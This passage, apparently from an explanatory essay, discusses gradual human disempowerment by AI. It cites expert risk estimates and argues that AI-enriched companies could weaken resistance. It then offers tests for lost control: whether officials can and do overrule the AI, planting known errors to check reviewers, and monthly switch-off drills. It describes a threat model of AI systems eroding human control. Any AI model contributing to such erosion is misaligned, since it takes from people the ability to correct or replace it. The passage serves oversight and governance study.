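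Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies enriched by AI would weaken this resistance by spending money to influence governments and public opinion, but they don't estimate how often resistance would fail. Jedlička also allows for bad outcomes. His list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, and he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be severely disruptive. One of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if things carry on as they are, citing gradual disempowerment, and at 5 per cent with practical safeguards.

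Governments can also refuse or wait, and in ordinary politics they often lose little by doing so. Suppose an AI prepares an amendment in an hour and a committee's staff then take two days to check it. A rival that skips the check gains two days, which helps only if a deadline falls within them. Most parliamentary deadlines are known weeks ahead, so both sides can leave time for checking. The pressure to skip it is much stronger in war and in some markets, where the other side can act at any moment.

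### How to tell help from loss of control

Following an AI's advice isn't in itself a sign that people are losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment, and a minister who accepts good advice hasn't lost any power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. It counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. So the most useful signs concern what people could still do if they disagreed with the AI.

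| Question | Sign of assistance | Sign of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the AI? | A named official with the time and information to do so | Nobody, or someone who needs the AI's help to understand the case |
| How often do they? | Often enough to catch most of its known errors | Almost never, even when it is wrong |
| Could they do the work without it? | Yes, more slowly | No, because the staff, skills or records have gone |

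A formal right to overrule an AI can be worthless. If overruling it takes a ten-page justification and accepting its advice takes one click, most busy officials will accept the advice. They may also fear being blamed for a mistake the AI would have avoided. It is therefore better to look at what happened to the last few people who overruled the AI than to read the rules.

How often an official overrules an AI is hard to interpret by itself. An official who accepts 995 of 1,000 recommendations may be careless, or the AI may be very good. An office can test which is true by planting cases with known errors. If it plants 20 and the official catches 18, the checking works and a high acceptance rate is no cause for alarm. If the official catches only two, their approval is little evidence that a recommendation is sound.

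An office can test whether people could manage alone by switching the AI off for a day each month. A legislature's drafting staff might take a week over an amendment that normally takes an hour, which would be inconvenient but safe. If they couldn't produce a valid amendment, the members could vote to dismiss the AI but couldn't legislate without it. The Polish doctors' results suggest starting these tests early and comparing the scores with those from before the AI arrived.
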